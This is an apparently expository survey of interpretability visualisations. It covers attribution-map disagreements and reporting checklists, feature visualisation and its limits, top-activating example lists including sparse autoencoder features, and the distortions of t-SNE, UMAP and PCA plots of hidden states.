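The map marks the evidence for $B$ over $A$, so the model should rank $A$ above $B$ once that evidence is removed. But the model already ranked $A$ above $B$ before the removal, so a poor map can also score fairly well. The published tables don't include a random map, which would show how much of each score comes from this initial ranking.

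The tests covered four image classifiers released by 2022: ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, the CCS values were 25.1 for Iterated Integrated Attributions, 22.6 for Grad-CAM, 22.1 for Score-CAM, 15.9 for SHAP and 13.5 for Integrated Gradients. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which integrates gradients through several layers, ranked first on all four scores for every classifier and dataset. Some of its inventors also wrote this study.

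For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the five methods ranked in the same order on all four scores. These results give little reason to choose a different method for each question, although the number being explained should still change with the question. Elisha and colleagues conclude that group questions are easier to explain than class questions because the group scores, PGS and CGS, were higher. That inference is weak because the four formulas measure different quantities. The study had no human participants, so it provides no evidence about how often people ask each question.

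### Missing captions and calculation errors

Authors rarely say what a heatmap measures, so a doctor who sees two correct heatmaps labelled "explanation" can still draw a false conclusion from either.

Some disagreements also come from calculation errors. With two steps, the standard approximation of Integrated Gradients samples the alarm's path only at $t = 1/2$ and $t = 1$, both above the cap, and gives (0, 0). Twenty steps give (0.3, 0.6), and 300 give (0.33, 0.66). Sundararajan and colleagues found the usual 20 to 300 steps accurate to within 5 per cent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in output. For the alarm, that change is 1, so a total of 0 or 0.9 shows an error.

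This check doesn't catch sampling noise in Shapley values. A program that tries ten random orders of the two sensors will give one sensor an attribution of at least 0.7 in about a third of runs. The attributions still always add up to exactly 1, because each order distributes the whole change in output.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME sometimes assigned different importance, or even opposite signs, to the same range of feature values. The possible causes they suggest include interactions between features, sparse data and locally unstable behaviour. A user can't tell which of these is responsible just by looking at the conflicting results.

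### Checking whether a disagreement is substantive

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist to make these choices visible:

| Part | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the picture displays it; the baseline |
| The method | The value function or distribution of altered inputs; the path or sampling design; the mathematical guarantees; the approximation error and random seeds |
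| The evidence | Results of a randomisation test; measures of faithfulness and stability; known failures that could apply |

An example report for an imaginary Integrated Gradients study specifies a blurred image as the baseline and 200 steps, with an error below 1 per cent compared with 2,000 steps. Another researcher could reproduce the map from such a report. A patient or loan applicant would probably get more from a plain-language caption, such as "These are the regions whose removal would lower the score for husky."

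For two methods that disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend four steps:

1. Make sure that both explain the same output, such as the same class score, and use the same features, such as pixels or regions.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with many more samples or steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps reveal no difference that could explain it.

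These steps would rule out many published comparisons. For example, Krishna and colleagues found almost no correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on images. Both methods score pixels, but only Integrated Gradients has a baseline, so the comparison fails at the second step.

However, this procedure would count Integrated Gradients and Shapley values as substantively disagreeing on the alarm, although both are correct. They explain the same output with the same features, baseline and value function, and neither has any approximation error. The second step should therefore also compare paths. An engineer could then choose between (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2) by finding out whether smoke usually reaches both sensors together or one at a time.

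## Images and examples that show what a unit responds to

Attribution maps cannot show what a channel or other unit detects in general, so researchers use feature visualisation or lists of the real inputs that activate the unit most.

### From noise to a picture

Feature visualisation usually starts from random noise. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, each step moves the pixels a little way along the gradient:

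$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, \nabla_x\, a(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), the process may stop when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a set number of steps.

Simply optimizing an image to activate a unit does not work well. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) tried this on GoogLeNet in *Feature Visualization* and got images full of fine, meaningless patterns that still activated the units strongly. They did not fully understand the cause, but some layers skip positions as they process an image, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

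The remedy is a prior, an assumption about what natural images look like. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on extreme pixel values was an early example. Olah and colleagues arrange the options from weakest to strongest:

| Prior | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | The pixels can take any values | Noise dominates |
| Frequency penalty | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Real edges fade too |
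| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step | Usually needs a second prior as well |
| Learned prior | Uses a separate model of realistic images to guide the search | Details may come from that model |
| Dataset examples | Allows only real images | Includes anything that tends to occur alongside the feature |

Olah and colleagues ran their own method for 2,560 steps. At each step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. It also adjusted waves of colour instead of single pixels, which made the pictures much clearer. They could not tell whether this change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different pictures.

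### One unit, several pictures

For one GoogLeNet channel, the basic method produced an image with eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images for the channel together, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs that activated the channel confirmed this in broad terms, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. Images generated for another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. The reward for variety can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

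The prior matters just as much in recent work. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied the technique to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. They visualised features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Like the features in attribution graphs, these features are usually easier to interpret than neurons.

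Every test case that started from noise collapsed into noise. The starting image had to be one that the generator produced while the feature was artificially amplified. One feature first appeared as a muddy texture. With stronger transformations and an extra penalty, it became a clean, cable-like shape, and the dataset images that activated the feature also showed cables.

That match is encouraging, but the researchers had chosen the settings that looked better on the first 30 features. For one setting, they tried both options on every feature and reported the better result. The pictures are therefore recognisable partly because of this selection.

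Methods that use a learned prior, such as an image generator, are the most likely to add details that the unit doesn't respond to. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until Stable Diffusion generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron in a classifier. The image looks realistic because Stable Diffusion makes realistic images. If the neuron responds only to stripes, the generator may well add a whole zebra, and a viewer can't tell from the image alone which features the neuron responds to.

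### Comparing how a network processes pictures and photographs

If a visualisation explains how a network recognises cats in photographs, the network should process the visualisation much as it processes photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on an unmodified GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used Olah and colleagues' method to visualise units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one known class.

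For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produced. They compared:

- photographs of the same class, which gives an average correlation $r_{\text{same}}$
- photographs of different classes, which gives $r_{\text{diff}}$
- a class visualisation and photographs of that class, which gives $r_{\text{vis}}$

They then rescaled the result so that 1 means "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 means "as similar as two photographs of unrelated classes":

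$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each and sampled the comparisons. They excluded photographs that the network misclassified.

The score stayed near 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a cat visualisation was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

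The score was low in the earliest layers, which would matter little by itself because a synthetic image can reasonably have unusual colours and edges. It was also low in middle layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

Unfamiliar content alone does not explain why the visualisations fail this test. The researchers also tested two other photograph collections, one with new photographs of the same classes and one, called NINCO, with only objects outside the network's 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same class in these collections much more alike than it processed visualisations and ordinary photographs. However, a visualisation may differ more from the network's training images than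 anything in NINCO does.

Layout is another possible cause. The correlation compares activations position by position, but visualisations often repeat a motif across the whole frame, while the object in a photograph tends to be near the centre. A visualisation that shows the right parts in different positions would therefore score lower. The experiment also covered only one network, one visualisation method and last-layer units, so the results may not apply to hidden units or newer models.

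Passing the test would not prove that a picture is accurate either. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if a unit responds only to grass, and every cow in the data stands on grass, a realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would still pass.

They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes.

### What the highest point reveals about a function

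Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much a unit's most activating input reveals about its activation on other inputs. In their proofs, they even assume the reader knows the exact inputs with the highest and lowest activations, and both activation values.

Even linear units can defeat such a reader. Take images with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two units:

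$$f = 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 0.1, \qquad g = 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2 + 0.9$$

The units $f$ and $g$ both reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and their minimum of 0 when the colours are swapped, so their visualisations are identical. But when both pixels are white, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1, because $f$ depends mainly on the first pixel and $g$ on the second. The visualisations don't show how much each pixel affects the unit's output.

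If a unit's activations range from 0 to 1, a reader who guesses 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.5. For most kinds of function, no way of reading the visualisation guarantees a smaller error. The table shows how much the reader must already know about the unit to have such a guarantee.

| What the reader knows about the unit | Can predict its activation? | Can tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
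|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its output can change only at a known maximum rate | No | Only if that rate is low |
| It is linear, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with a single input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A colour photograph has many thousands of input values, so the useful guarantees cover almost nothing that anyone wants to visualise.

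The main weakness of these results is that they cover only the worst case. They prove that every way of reading the pictures fails on some possible unit, but not that training often produces such units. People do beat chance at choosing which of two photographs activates a unit more, though *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that real images helped them more than synthetic ones. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that a viewer cannot know beforehand whether a unit is misleading. They leave open how often ordinary training produces misleading units.

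The theory's standard is also demanding, since a researcher may want to know only what activates a unit most. But a label such as "dog fur detector" is a claim about how the unit responds to ordinary photographs, and knowing what activates it most isn't enough to support that claim.

Geirhos and colleagues still call the technique a useful tool for analysing hidden units. They recommend it for exploring ideas rather than confirming them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples. In the case of the fur channel, the hypothesis came from the synthetic pictures and was then tested against the photographs.

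### Methods designed to give more natural pictures

*Feature Accentuation* responds directly to the finding about processing. Its method starts from a real photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and penalises changes to the activations $h$ in an earlier layer:

$$\max_x\; a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert h(x) - h(x_0)\rVert$$

With no penalty, the picture drifts far from the photograph, and with too strong a penalty it hardly changes. A penalty on the pixels allows only faint, scattered patterns, while a penalty on a late layer lets invented shapes appear.

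The resulting pictures passed Geirhos and colleagues' test. On average, they were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. This is partly to be expected, because the method starts from a photograph and explicitly rewards natural activations. An exaggerated typical example may also resemble each member of a class more than the members resemble each other.

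The method can still mislead. When the researchers increased the score for "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, the picture changed substantially, even though the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. They therefore combine each picture with an attribution map that hides irrelevant regions, which reintroduces the uncertainties of attribution.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until the distributions of its activations in several layers match those of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit's activation. Repeated motifs become rarer because they would produce too many high activations.

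The new pictures are much easier to recognise than those made by MACO, a leading earlier method. The researchers made class pictures for ResNet-50 and used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to identify the class. CLIP was right for 66.6 per cent of the new pictures, 12.9 per cent of MACO's and 69.1 per cent of real photographs. ResNet-50 itself assigned the intended class to 99.9 per cent of the new pictures but only 29.4 per cent of MACO's.

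A recognisable picture can still misrepresent what a unit responds to. If all the reference photographs of cows include grass, matching their activations will tend to put grass in the generated picture whether or not the cow unit uses it. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting activations with layer-wise relevance propagation, but the picture's accuracy then depends on whether that attribution method has identified the right activations.

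### Lists of the strongest examples

The other common display is a list of the real inputs that activate a unit most. It also works for text, which has no pixels to adjust smoothly, and is now the usual way to inspect features in language models.

The examples that most activate a unit depend on the dataset searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had searched only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported label for the neuron.

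To find out how common this was, the researchers used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether a group was a top-ten list or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' lists but only 14 per cent of the random samples. The patterns were therefore real features of the lists. However, they varied between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. That average is rough because the annotators read only 25 neuron lists.

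They also made lists for random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. These lists contained patterns 82 per cent of the time. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It represents each sentence as a point in a high-dimensional space, where similar sentences lie close together and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences farthest along almost any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic. That topic can change between collections because each has different sentences at its edge. The researchers also found some directions that tracked a concept across collections.

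They recommend testing a label on several datasets. Merging the datasets may not be enough, because when they compared a neuron's top-ten lists from two collections, the ranges of activation overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, a merged top ten would come entirely from one collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) searched the Pile, a large mixture of text collections, and counted how many of its parts contributed to each list. Every list drew on at least two, though the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur.

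Even with a good dataset, a top-ten list shows only the examples that activate a unit most strongly, which is 0.005 per cent of a dataset of 200,000 sentences. If a unit responds very strongly to song titles and moderately to any quoted phrase, the list may show only song titles, even if quoted phrases account for most of the unit's activity. Olah and colleagues point out that a dataset can also provide examples at every level of activation, so a display could easily include moderate and weak ones.

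Synthetic images can sometimes reveal a pattern that is hard to notice in a list of dataset images alone. For one feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski found dataset images with no object or texture in common. The synthetic images consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the dataset images turned out to share that diagonal composition.

### Displays of sparse autoencoder features

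A modern sparse autoencoder typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026). That is too many for anyone to read every feature's list of examples, so researchers usually have a language model read them and write a label for each feature. One feature might respond to "integral" and "algebra", another to misspellings such as "freind". But *DECODE* warns that two features may respond to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms with no discernible difference between them, and a neat list for either would hide this.

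In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to activate on text they should respond to. They used a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from 2024. For each feature, they gave another language model 15 activating examples and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it.

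Most features did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Unrepresentative texts did not cause these low scores. In a blind comparison, people rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples.

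The 82 features are only 6 per cent of the group, and some may be there by chance. With ten texts, a feature whose true sensitivity is 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15 per cent of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores. The problem may also be larger, because the researchers had already excluded 79 per cent of the features they sampled, either for being too rare or for failing to respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

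One known cause of such gaps is that a general feature can fail to activate when a more specific one does. For example, a "mathematics" feature may not respond to a sentence about algebra if there is a separate "algebra" feature. Its top examples would still all be about mathematics, so a reader could wrongly assume that a text that doesn't activate it contains no mathematics. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew larger. They also found that giving the text-writing model an automatically generated label made its texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

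Readers see only the features that someone has selected. *DifFRACT* (2026), which studies the image generator FLUX.1, displays 256 of the 49,152 features in each of its dictionaries (about 0.5 per cent). It selects them by a score based on how strongly and how often they activate, and illustrates each with the five prompts, out of 100,000, that activate it most. Using a published rule is better than picking features by hand, but the selected features may not be typical of the rest.

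*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that when features are ranked by how much their removal changes the model, the top ones often depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder. In the affected models, a single direction dominates the activations, and many of the top-ranked features merely help to reproduce it. Training a second autoencoder on the same model could therefore change which features appear at the top of the display. The paper recommends another selection rule, which finds features that are both important and reproducible without retraining the autoencoder.

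## Two-dimensional plots of a model's internal representations

Embedding plots are meant to show how a whole layer organises its inputs, which pictures of single units don't show. Each dot represents the layer's hidden state for one input, meaning its full list of activations. If sentences about sport and sentences about politics form separate clumps, the layer presumably distinguishes the two topics.

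In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a 2025 review, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and 19 colleagues compare two-dimensional plots to microscopes. The plots can reveal things nobody thought to look for, such as mislabelled or duplicated data. The reviewers want analysts to use other methods to test whatever they notice in a plot.

Flattening high-dimensional data into two dimensions distorts the distances between points. At most three points on a page can all be the same distance from one another, whereas 1,001 points can in a space of 1,000 dimensions. If 10,000 points are equally far apart in the original space, any two-dimensional plot must place some pair at least 100 times as far apart as another, and so shows structure that isn't in the data. Distances in real high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, because they tend to become similar as the number of dimensions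 grows.

### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and uses the two as the plot's axes. Two points that are far apart can therefore appear at the same spot if they differ only in directions that the plot leaves out.

PCA at least measures how much a plot loses, as the share of variance that its two axes miss. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which plots sensitivity measurements for individual tokens (words or pieces of words), two components account for about 98 per cent of the variance. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which plots a language model's hidden states during arithmetic, two components account for only 18 per cent. Its PCA plot shows rough groups by digit but hides finer strands that appear with other methods.

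The other two common methods give up on preserving all distances and try to keep neighbours together. For t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between hidden states $i$ and $j$. The program first computes affinities, which are the weights that point $i$ gives to its neighbours:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

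The weights for each point add up to 1. The scale $\sigma_i$ controls how fast they fall with distance, and the program chooses it separately for every point to satisfy

$$-\sum_j P_{j|i}\log_2 P_{j|i} = \log_2 \rho$$

The user sets the perplexity, $\rho$, which is roughly the number of neighbours that receive significant weight. If a point's weight were spread equally over 30 neighbours, with none on the rest, its perplexity would be exactly 30. The program then averages the weight from $i$ to $j$ with the weight from $j$ to $i$ and divides by the number of points, $n$, so that $P_{ij} = (P_{j|i} + P_{i|j})/2n$.

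Dots on the page have affinities too. If $y_i$ is the position of dot $i$, then

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

The program moves the dots to make the two sets of affinities as similar as possible, by minimising

$$\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

This sum penalises placing close neighbours far apart much more than placing distant points side by side. The program stops when no small movement of the points lowers the sum. Many layouts can meet that condition, so the final layout depends on the starting positions.

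Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked dots together and pushes all dots apart. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP's attraction is stronger than t-SNE's, which makes its clusters more compact. Its main settings are the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between dots, so the analyst partly chooses how tight the clusters are. *Explainable Iterative Data Visualization Refinement via an LLM Agent* (Susam and Mu, 2026) states that a t-SNE perplexity below about 5 usually breaks a continuous band into fragments, while one above about 50 merges separate clusters.

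Several features of t-SNE and UMAP plots tempt readers to conclude too much:

| What the reader sees | Tempting conclusion | Why it may be false |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster is larger than another | Its hidden states vary more | t-SNE adapts $\sigma_i$ to the local density, so tight and loose groups can come out the same size |
| A wide gap separates two clusters | The layer separates them sharply | A tiny difference in distance can produce the same gap |
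| Two clusters are next to each other | The layer treats them as similar | Neither method preserves distances between clusters |
| No dot stands apart | There are no unusual inputs | t-SNE pulls outliers towards other points |

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpreted distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances.

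### Strong and weak clusters can give the same plot

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, measure separation mainly with the silhouette score. For one point, let $a$ be the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average score is close to 1 for distant, compact clusters and 0 when there is no separation. Researchers have proved that for any clustered dataset, there is another whose average score is smaller by any chosen factor, yet t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs for both at every perplexity.

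The cause is that t-SNE ignores any constant $C$ added to all the squared distances:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2 + C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The first factor on the right is the same for all of point $i$'s neighbours, so it appears in every term of the numerator and denominator of $P_{j|i}$ and cancels. The affinities therefore don't change, and the layout depends only on them.

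Suppose two equal clusters have squared distances of 1 within each cluster and 9 between them. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance gives the following:

| | Original data | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 1,009 |
| Distance within a cluster | 1 | 31.64 |
| Distance between clusters | 3 | 31.76 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |
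| Weight of a same-cluster neighbour relative to one in the other cluster, with $\sigma_i = 1$ | 55 | 55 |

In the original data, a point is three times as far from points in the other cluster as from points in its own. After the shift, points in the other cluster are only 0.4 per cent farther away than points in its own. The t-SNE plot shows the same two clearly separated clusters in both cases.

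However, every point is still closer to its own cluster than to the other, so the plot correctly shows which points are closer and misleads only about how much closer they are. Bergam and colleagues built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its clusters were far less separated than the original's, but its t-SNE plot and the ranking of its distances were practically indistinguishable from the original's.

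Ignoring the constant can be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Random noise spread thinly over a very large number of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Such noise can almost hide two real clusters in the raw distances, and t-SNE can reveal them. A plot with clearly separated clusters may therefore show a real distinction, but the reader can't tell from the plot whether that distinction is a large or a tiny part of the hidden state.

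Many analysts reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact equality, but datasets with very different separation still gave similar plots in the researchers' experiments. UMAP also produced similar clusters for the real cells and the impostor, although in different positions.

### Nearly identical data can give different plots

The same property also means that datasets with nearly identical distances can produce very different plots. For example, two datasets might describe the same sentences, with one clustering them by topic and the other by length, and both having squared distances of 1 within clusters and 9 between them. If an analyst adds 1,000 to every squared distance, each becomes 1,001 or 1,009, so the squared distance between any two sentences differs by no more than 0.8 per cent between the datasets. Yet t-SNE still arranges one plot by topic and the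 other by length.

Bergam and colleagues proved that any two plots t-SNE can produce from the same number of points can also come from two datasets that are as similar as one likes. They demonstrated this with 200 points whose squared distances were all within 1 per cent of one another, and got strikingly different plots. So when all the points are about equally far apart, t-SNE can turn minute differences into the main feature of a picture. Someone had to design those differences, however, so the theorem doesn't mean that every real plot is unstable.

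The researchers drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added a single point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, the central point is closer to most points than any other point is, so it takes a large share of the other points' affinity. The UMAP plot changed less when one such point was added, but it did change when several were.

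They also tested vectors that RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, computed for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 of these central points could halve the topics' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot. Newer models differ greatly from RoBERTa, but the theorems concern the plotting method, so they apply to hidden states from any model.

### Outliers

A t-SNE plot is a poor choice for a safety team looking for inputs that a model represents in a highly unusual way. t-SNE makes the weights on each point's neighbours add up to 1, however far away the point is, so the layout has to put it near some of them.

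Bergam and colleagues defined an outlier number, roughly the gap between one point and all the others divided by the width of the group formed by the others. They proved that in a large t-SNE plot this number can't exceed about 3.3, even if its value in the original data is a million. In the plots they examined, it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate.

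### Limits on every two-dimensional plot

A better algorithm might avoid t-SNE's particular faults, but it would still have only two dimensions to work with. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask only that a layout keep neighbours close and non-neighbours farther away. They treat the data as a network in which a link joins each pair of neighbours, and require some radius $r$ such that

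$$\text{neighbours: distance} < r, \qquad \text{non-neighbours: distance} \geq \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a reader could recover every link by checking which dots lie within $r$ of each other. A smaller $\alpha$ allows some overlap, but even then, for almost all networks, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points. A page has only two dimensions, so with enough points some neighbours must end up in the wrong place. In ordinary flat space with $\alpha = 1$, almost every network of $n$ points needs many more dimensions, at least about $n/15$, which is more than 660 for 10,000 points.

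This result about almost all networks does not necessarily apply to almost all datasets, because a typical network links about half of all pairs at random, and no one would expect hidden states to look like that. Snoeck and colleagues also studied sparse networks in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. Most of these still need a number of dimensions that grows with the number of points, although it is far fewer than $n/15$. Chains, rings and fully linked groups fit easily into a few dimensions. How much a particular plot loses depends on where its data falls between these cases.

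Clear clusters usually don't remove the problem. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE recovers well-separated, roughly round clusters, but Snoeck and colleagues point out that those proofs concern whole clusters, while theirs concerns individual neighbours. A plot can put every sentence about sport in the right cluster and still place a sentence about tennis beside the wrong sentences within that cluster.

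The earlier proofs also show only that strong clusters in the data lead to clusters in the plot, and a plot can have clusters even when the data has no strong ones. Bergam and colleagues cite real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to show because the separation was weaker than the proofs require.

### The dispute over plots of single cells

Biologists have argued about these plots more than anyone, because they routinely use them to display the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original data. The average mismatch was consistently above 0.7 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of the 30 cells. The plots also distorted the distances between cell types, whose ranking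 had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the ranking in the original data.

Chari and Pachter also trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant. The elephant plot did as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of how well a plot preserves distances and spread. They concluded that plots like those made by t-SNE and UMAP are counter-productive even for exploring data.

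Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but objected to the measures, since t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve distances. They instead measured how often a cell's neighbours in the plot belonged to its own cell type. This was more than 90 per cent of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less than 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. Because the cell types came from clustering, the test could have favoured methods that draw clusters, so they repeated it on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

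The two sides' findings are compatible. Lause and colleagues also found that every method preserved fewer than 40 per cent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours. Most of the dots around a cell in the plot are therefore cells of the same type, but most are not its nearest neighbours in the original data. If the same holds for language models, a plot would be better evidence that a layer groups sentences by topic than that it represents two particular sentences as nearly identical.

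Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data, which they take as a sign that distances in so many dimensions are uninformative. This result deserves more suspicion, because the scores would also be higher if the plots exaggerated the separation between clusters, as Bergam and colleagues later proved t-SNE can do. Both explanations may be partly right.

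### A radio receiver's activations

In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) studied DeepRx, a neural network that decodes radio signals. To find out whether its layers sort signals into distinct groups, they ran a clustering algorithm on the activations, with and without UMAP.

For one layer near the output, the researchers first used UMAP to reduce the activations to five dimensions. The clustering algorithm then found 1,176 clusters containing about 24,000 signals, or roughly 20 each. These clusters had no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, the algorithm found 139 clusters containing about 19,000 signals, and some of these clusters corresponded to very clean or very noisy reception. The researchers suspect that UMAP had split a continuous structure into pieces.

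This explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows the correct number of clusters. In two-dimensional UMAP plots of the same network, the signals instead formed a continuous band from noisy to clean. Reception quality varies continuously, and Tuononen and colleagues consider the band physically plausible. They could judge this only because they knew how noisy each signal was. An analyst without that information might have reported finding 1,176 concepts.

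### Checking an embedding plot

The easiest way to check a plot is to rerun the dimensionality-reduction program with different settings and random seeds. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) did this with UMAP on hidden states from GPT-2 and LLaMa, two older language models. The main patterns recurred, but some LLaMa plots contained outliers that squeezed the other points into a small area. Dissimilar outliers could also land almost on the same spot.

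Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, measured this variation for a version of t-SNE that draws networks. Even after they rotated the layouts to match as closely as possible, dots moved between seeds by roughly 17 to 27 per cent of their typical distance from the centre. Differences between settings need a different interpretation from differences between seeds, because a new perplexity changes the affinities that the layout is meant to preserve.

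Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, recommend starting t-SNE from a PCA layout, which helps it represent the large-scale arrangement of the data. But if every run starts from the same layout, agreement between runs is weak evidence that the plot is stable. More runs also give the analyst more plots to choose from, so a report should mention any that looked different from the one shown.

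Clusters that are stable across settings can still be exaggerated. The data with shifted distances produces the same clusters in the plot as the original data at every perplexity and with every seed. *The Shape of Addition* cites agreement between t-SNE and UMAP in support of its pattern, but this is only slightly better evidence. Both methods build their layouts from nearest neighbours, so they can make the same error, as attribution methods can.

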